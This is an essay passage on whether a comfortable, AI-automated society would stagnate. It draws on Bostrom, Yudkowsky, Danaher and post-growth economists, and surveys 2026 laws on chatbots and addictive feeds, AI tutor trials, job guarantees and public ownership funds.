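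Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could have more intense pleasures and richer experiences than present brains allow, and could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial challenges, such as going to a new planet and rebuilding civilisation from scratch. Other people would still give them some purposes, since a friend who wants you to sing at her wedding wants you, not a robot with a better voice.

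The hardest problem for Bostrom is that people in such a world could also adjust their own minds. The Economist cites Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who cures his boredom by giving himself new passions, from higher mathematics to table legs. If people can make themselves find anything meaningful, they can no longer judge whether something is worth doing by whether it feels meaningful. Bostrom's defenders can reply that evolution also gave people their present passions regardless of whether those were worthwhile, but this extends the problem to present passions without solving it.

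Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, wrote a series of essays on what he called fun theory in 2008 and 2009. He thought most utopias sounded dull, and he wanted to know in detail what a future worth living in would be like. He argued that removing every difficulty would be a mistake, and that people should have better challenges that get harder as their abilities grow. He also thought people should solve problems through their own efforts and keep learning things that are really new.

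One of these essays criticises the Culture, a rich and peaceful interstellar civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Its people live for centuries and can do almost anything they like, but enormously intelligent AIs called Minds run the civilisation and make nearly all the decisions that matter. Yudkowsky thought this deprived people of their destiny by making them minor characters in their own civilisation's story. He would have preferred not to create such superhuman persons, at least at first, and to let people grow more capable themselves. Banks seems to have seen this problem too, since his novels mostly follow outsiders or the few people who work as the Culture's spies and diplomats, rather than the billions who stay at home.

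But a life that is dull to read about can still be good to live. Nearly everyone today plays a minor part in world history, and a nurse in Leeds doesn't usually feel that her life is ruined because presidents play a larger one. Yudkowsky could answer that her patients need her, whereas nobody in the Culture needs anyone. That's a real difference, but to keep people needing each other, an AI would have to let them suffer from problems it could fix.

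Danaher is much more positive about a life of play. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that people should welcome the end of most work and could find a good life in games, broadly defined to include sports and crafts. He draws on Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, for example, but that wouldn't be playing golf. Games let people develop skill, cooperate and achieve difficult things, and they don't depend on scarcity.

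Suits raised the best objection. His character the Grasshopper has a vision in which people in utopia become convinced that they are only playing games, decide that their lives are therefore worthless, and vanish. Many people would share some of that feeling. Curing a disease seems a greater achievement than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, because it leaves somebody better off. Danaher can accept that games lack this kind of value and still point out that they have many of the other kinds.

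His argument does little to defend the go-gently scenario, where people are mostly spectators. A world of keen climbers, chess players and amateur mathematicians would still be stagnant, but it would be far better than the story's America. Much of what seems bad about that America is how passive its people are, and they could change that without leaving Earth or discovering anything.

### If the machines carry on

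Some people would be content for AI to take over humanity's ambitions. *A gentle apocalypse*, an essay posted online, describes a future much like this, in which games and AI friends satisfy people so well that they stop having children and happily die out. It argues that this may not be so bad, because AI will have learned from everything people valued and wanted, which would make it humanity's child, and parents expect their children to replace them.

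One reader objected that machines might understand human values perfectly without sharing them. Another worry is that the essay pictures AI as a statistical model and sets aside whether it is conscious, which is the most important question here. If AI isn't conscious, machines that inherited our civilisation could maintain it, but nobody would be there to enjoy it, as in the busy civilisation Bostrom describes.

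If the machines are conscious and happy, however, on the total view it hardly matters whether their biological ancestors spent the last few decades watching videos, because Bostrom's figure of 10^54 years already assumes that most future minds run on computers. On Adams's view, the value of such a future would depend on whether the machines were continuing human projects. An AI that finished physics because people had wanted to understand the universe would be continuing one, but an AI that converted planets into something people never cared about would not. Both views would count some machine futures as successes, but neither gives a reason to hope that people retire early, since conscious machines could expand while people were still trying things themselves.

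### Is it enough that people like it?

Suppose most people in 2035 say that they are happy and wouldn't change anything. It would be arrogant to ignore them, but their answers may be weak evidence that their lives are good. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what is available, like those of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried that very poor people may learn to want little and report being satisfied, which gives everyone else an excuse to do nothing.

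OpenConnection's users have had too much of what is easy, unlike the poor people Sen describes, and their desires may have narrowed to what the feed supplies. Status quo bias would make them more likely to approve of their lives, whatever those lives were like. The same bias affects people today, who may recoil from the scenario partly because it is unfamiliar.

Outside influence alone can't discredit a desire. Parents, schools and churches shape what children want, and an Amish farmer's love of farming is no less real because he grew up with it. How the influence worked and whether the person could have discovered an alternative seem more important. A teacher who gives a child a taste for music usually wants her to learn to judge music for herself. The company in the story has no such aim, since it profits from every hour of viewing, and it also controls much of what its users hear about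 the rest of the world.

Bostrom argues more generally that people may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to find out and to change course. Even if a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, and everyone agreed on one, they might choose a future that only looked best at the time. On that argument, a comfortable society that said it was content would deserve a good deal of trust if it could still change its mind, but much less if it had forgotten how to do anything else.

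People could test their contentment by giving up the feed for a while and seeing whether they wanted it back. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues came close to this, and on average people didn't fully return to their old habits.

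## What could keep a comfortable society from stagnating?

Few people will give up an absorbing app to find out whether they really like it, so in 2026 governments began to change the apps, mostly to protect children. Other proposals address lost skills, the lack of useful things to do, or the concentration of power. Most of the people behind these efforts were worried about more immediate problems than stagnation, such as teenage suicide or unemployment, and solving those wouldn't necessarily sustain long-run ambition.

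### Limits on feeds and companions

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law named after Raine, which OpenAI supported (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to work out every user's age or treat all users as children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (National Law Review) lists the default settings for children, which only a parent can change.

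Newsom also signed a law on social networks that day. Knowingly breaking it carries a penalty of up to $50,000 per child, according to National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?* Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) covers a similar chatbot law in New York. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* and The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* describe two laws the European Commission has proposed.

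| Measure | Main limits | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, chatbots | By default, one hour at a time and two hours a day, with no memory of earlier conversations and no push notifications | Under-18s | Starts in January 2027, with most duties from July |
| California, social networks | No autoplay or personalised feeds | Under-16s | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York, chatbots | No flattery, claims to be human or hints of a personal relationship | Under-18s | Starts in January 2027 |
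| EU KIDS Act | No social media accounts under 13 and supervised ones until 15; chatbots must not foster emotional dependence | Under-18s | Proposed in September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | A way to switch off endless scrolling and other addictive features | Everyone | Proposed in November 2026 |

It is too early to know what effects these measures have, and experience with older ones is discouraging. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s is now a year old, but CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* mentions reports that many teenagers still use the platforms. Newsom gave this as a reason for restricting features instead of accounts. In 2019 China limited children to 90 minutes of online games on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al.,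 2023) examined seven billion hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy play became rarer. The study couldn't separate children's accounts from adults', so it could have missed a change among children.

Most of the idle people in the go-gently story are adults, and only the Digital Fairness Act would cover them. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues is the best guide to what the act's off switch might do. People who received a tool for limiting their own phone use cut it by 16%, but a switch deep in a settings menu would probably do less. Some members of the European Parliament therefore want addictive features to stay off until a user turns them on. The Brussels Times reports that one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, called the Commission's version a "historic mistake".

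Laws written for today's feeds could also fail to cover AI-generated ones. According to National Law Review, California's ban on personalised feeds concerns user-generated content. OpenConnection's clips come mostly from the company's own AI, so ShutAI's lawyers could argue that this ban doesn't cover its feed, although the ban on autoplay would still apply.

Critics mainly object that broad limits cut young people off from useful things. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Governor Newsom to veto California's social media law because it defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would amount to a full ban for under-16s (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A legal analysis found that Connecticut's chatbot law might in effect stop companies from offering any general-purpose chatbot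 to under-18s (cited in IBTimes UK, *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*).

Adults could also use their own AI to defend themselves. Drago and Laine suggest "internet gloves", AI that fetches what a person wants from a platform without exposing them to the rest of it. Someone who scrolls against their better judgement might gladly use this, but someone who enjoys the feed wouldn't bother.

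### AI that teaches instead of answering

Rules against dependence on AI can hinder learning. A good tutor remembers a student's mistakes, but under California's default settings, a general-purpose chatbot that helps a 14-year-old with algebra might forget last week's mistakes unless a parent changed the setting.

AI companies have published their own rules on dependence. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has included a section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it.

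Anthropic's test leaves people free to choose, but it wouldn't prevent enfeeblement, since everyone could reflect carefully and still decide not to study engineering. Published rules also don't show how models behave, and a company whose revenue depends on viewing time has less reason to adopt such rules than one that sells subscriptions to programmers.

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had conflicting results.

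- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. That would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and is more than a typical year's progress.
- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*) found that an AI tutor added little to the small gains from Khan Academy, a set of online lessons. Pupils seldom used the tutor.
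- At an American university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, according to *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al.). That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

The trials differed in too many ways to identify one cause. But teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may be why pupils used the tutor and used it to learn. The stronger pupils there gained most, so good tutoring could still leave many people behind. Even the gain in Sierra Leone is far below what some people hope for. In an essay on the benefits of AI, Rudolf and Florence cite a gain of two standard deviations from human tutoring and say it would be a big deal if AI could match it.

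Tennessee may be the most informative case for the go-gently scenario. Pupils there could reach a patient tutor with one click but mostly didn't, even though they still had grades to earn. In a world where nobody needs grades, a better tutor would mainly help people who already wanted to learn.

### Guaranteed jobs and civic roles

People might want to learn if somebody needed them to. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a universal basic income could leave a "meaning vacuum". It proposes using the profits from automation to guarantee people jobs in fields such as mental health support, education and environmental restoration, while AI does the work that people dislike. That division of work would take a deliberate decision, because AI isn't bringing it about by itself. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations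 and found that, with data from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be the least satisfying. With data from 2023, that pattern weakened or even reversed.

A job guarantee has been tested in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda had studied unemployment in the 1930s. From 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person there. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the programme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, partly by comparing people randomly assigned to start earlier or later. Besides income, participants gained status, social contact, a structure to their day and a sense of collective purpose, which are nearly all the benefits that Jahoda thought unemployed people lose. The jobs had no detectable effect on patience or willingness to take risks, which is a hint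 that work can restore purpose without making people more ambitious. The trial was small, and most of the participants' neighbours had ordinary jobs.

Guaranteed jobs might feel pointless if robots could do them better. A man who plants trees by hand may feel he is putting on a show if a machine could plant a thousand an hour. This is less of a problem in work that people want a person to do, such as visiting someone who is lonely or coaching a children's team. Civic roles have the same advantage. Juries give ordinary people real power even though professional judges could decide faster, and O'Neill and colleagues want citizens' assemblies to help decide how societies use AI. An assembly that chose which scientific questions AI should work on would let its members take part in discovery, even if none of them could follow the proofs.

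Rudolf and Florence are less worried about what people would do without jobs. They point to groups that have lived with little scarcity, including the Victorian upper class, some of whom took up serious science or art, and visitors to Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert. But the Victorians employed servants and had rivals to impress, and the festival's visitors choose to come and must bring their own food, water and shelter. Burning Man may be better evidence that people enjoy building something together than that they would flourish if machines provided everything.

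### Spreading ownership

Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible, and to make sure they own part of the AI economy by the time they no longer are. In the short run, developers would build tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. Cheap open models and control over their own data would help individuals and small firms compete with the largest AI companies. Later, each person would have AI agents aligned to them in detail, which would use that person's taste and local knowledge to earn money for them.

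They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, and they suggest a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies that would pay citizens a set percentage. Spreading powerful AI widely could help terrorists, so they want governments to first pay for defences such as better screening of DNA orders. They fear that without these defences, a catastrophe would give governments a reason to take control of AI and keep it.

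Drago and Laine accept that making people more productive won't work for ever. They hoped for at least a few years in which voters could organise and more people could acquire a share. That period may be short, since AI already leads part of Anthropic's research. The personal agents have a similar weakness, because once an owner's judgement adds nothing, a company's own agents can do the same work without paying her. Her income would then depend on the law or on what she already owned.

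The public fund therefore looks like the most durable part of the plan. Suppose it split a fixed tenth of national output among American adults, about $12,000 each today. After ten years of 20% annual growth, each would receive around $74,000 a year, while the story's UBI would still pay $12,000, about a sixth of its original share of output. But the fund's payments would depend on politicians. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half when the state was short of money.

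If wealth were more widely spread, the few people who wanted to attempt something large could pay for it without asking the owners of the machines. Most people wouldn't become ambitious, judging by lottery winners.

### Deciding what is enough

Many people who fear stagnation measure success by how far humanity expands. O'Neill and colleagues reject that measure. As post-growth economists, they think rich countries should pursue wellbeing, equality and sustainability instead of GDP growth. They want societies to "satisfice", or meet several needs well enough at once without pushing any single aim to an extreme. By that standard, a society that gave everyone a good life within the Earth's limits would be a success even if nobody ever left the planet.

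O'Neill and colleagues would still dislike much of the go-gently world. They warn that very cheap goods could lead to "hyper-materialism", in which consumption replaces purpose, and that endless pleasure can leave people unable to enjoy anything. One of their remedies comes from Ivan Illich, whose *Tools for Conviviality* distinguished tools that people control from tools that make people dependent. A "convivial" tool leaves its user more capable and independent. O'Neill and colleagues think specialised AI can be convivial, but not agents that make decisions for people. They favour the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's idea of a "scientist AI", which would explain the world to human researchers without acting in it.

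Allowing only tools would deal directly with the loss of skill, because people would still have to plan the experiments and act on the results. But a country that did this would have to wait longer for results like the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which agents found, while its rivals might not. The proposal therefore needs international agreement, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest running AI development through a shared institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

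Their other remedy is "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide democratically how much is enough. This differs from drifting into comfort because people would have discussed the choice and could reverse it. But a majority that capped energy and computing would also limit what a minority could attempt. Bostrom's example of permanent stagnation was a stable regime that blocks new technology, and a popular regime could do that as effectively as a tyrannical one.

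The case for limits also depends on how much people gain from growth. O'Neill and colleagues say that once people have met their needs, more income does little for their wellbeing. Rudolf and Florence found a correlation of 0.79 between life satisfaction and the logarithm of GDP per person across 142 countries. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because on a logarithmic scale each doubling of income goes with the same rise in satisfaction. An extra $1,000 per person therefore goes with a much smaller rise in Norway than in Malawi, but still a rise. Comparing countries can't show that the income causes the satisfaction.

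### Who may tell people to strive?

Rudolf and Florence expect people in a rich future to quarrel over small things and compete for status, and ask who would have the right to stop them. The same question applies to people who want to watch videos all day. They do no obvious harm to anyone, and a government that made them study physics would be treating adults like children.

This objection does not apply to some limits, because they help people do what they already want. The phone experiment suggests that many people use social media more than they want to. A law that helped them cut down would serve their own wishes, but it would do nothing about people who have thought it over and prefer a life of leisure.

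Children and later generations are a stronger reason to act, because they haven't chosen to stagnate. John Stuart Mill, a firm defender of personal freedom, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to abolish it. A contented generation that let all its schools and laboratories decay would similarly be using its freedom to reduce other people's.

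That is an argument for keeping ambition possible rather than compelling it. A state that compelled ambition would have to choose which goals people pursued, and people drafted into a space programme might come to hate space exploration. Keeping ambition possible means teaching children enough that they can choose a difficult life, letting groups leave, giving them access to capable machines, and making sure that some people can run important systems unaided. Airline pilots, for example, already practise flying by hand, although the autopilot does most of the flying.

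Even this takes some compulsion, because somebody has to pay for the schools and children have to attend them. But most countries already accept that, and it burdens contented adults much less than a duty to strive would.

Reversibility appeals to people who otherwise disagree about the scenario. People who value comfort keep it and are also protected from the kind of breakdown that kills Forster's characters. Those who want humanity to fill the galaxy lose little, since on Bostrom's figures the loss from a pause of a few centuries is tiny compared with the loss from a permanent stop. People who think space settlement would spread suffering might prefer to close that option for good, but they could still find the principle useful because it also counts against expansion that nobody can undo. A society that took the principle seriously would let settlers leave Earth, but it might forbid them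 to send ahead self-copying machines that nobody could call back.
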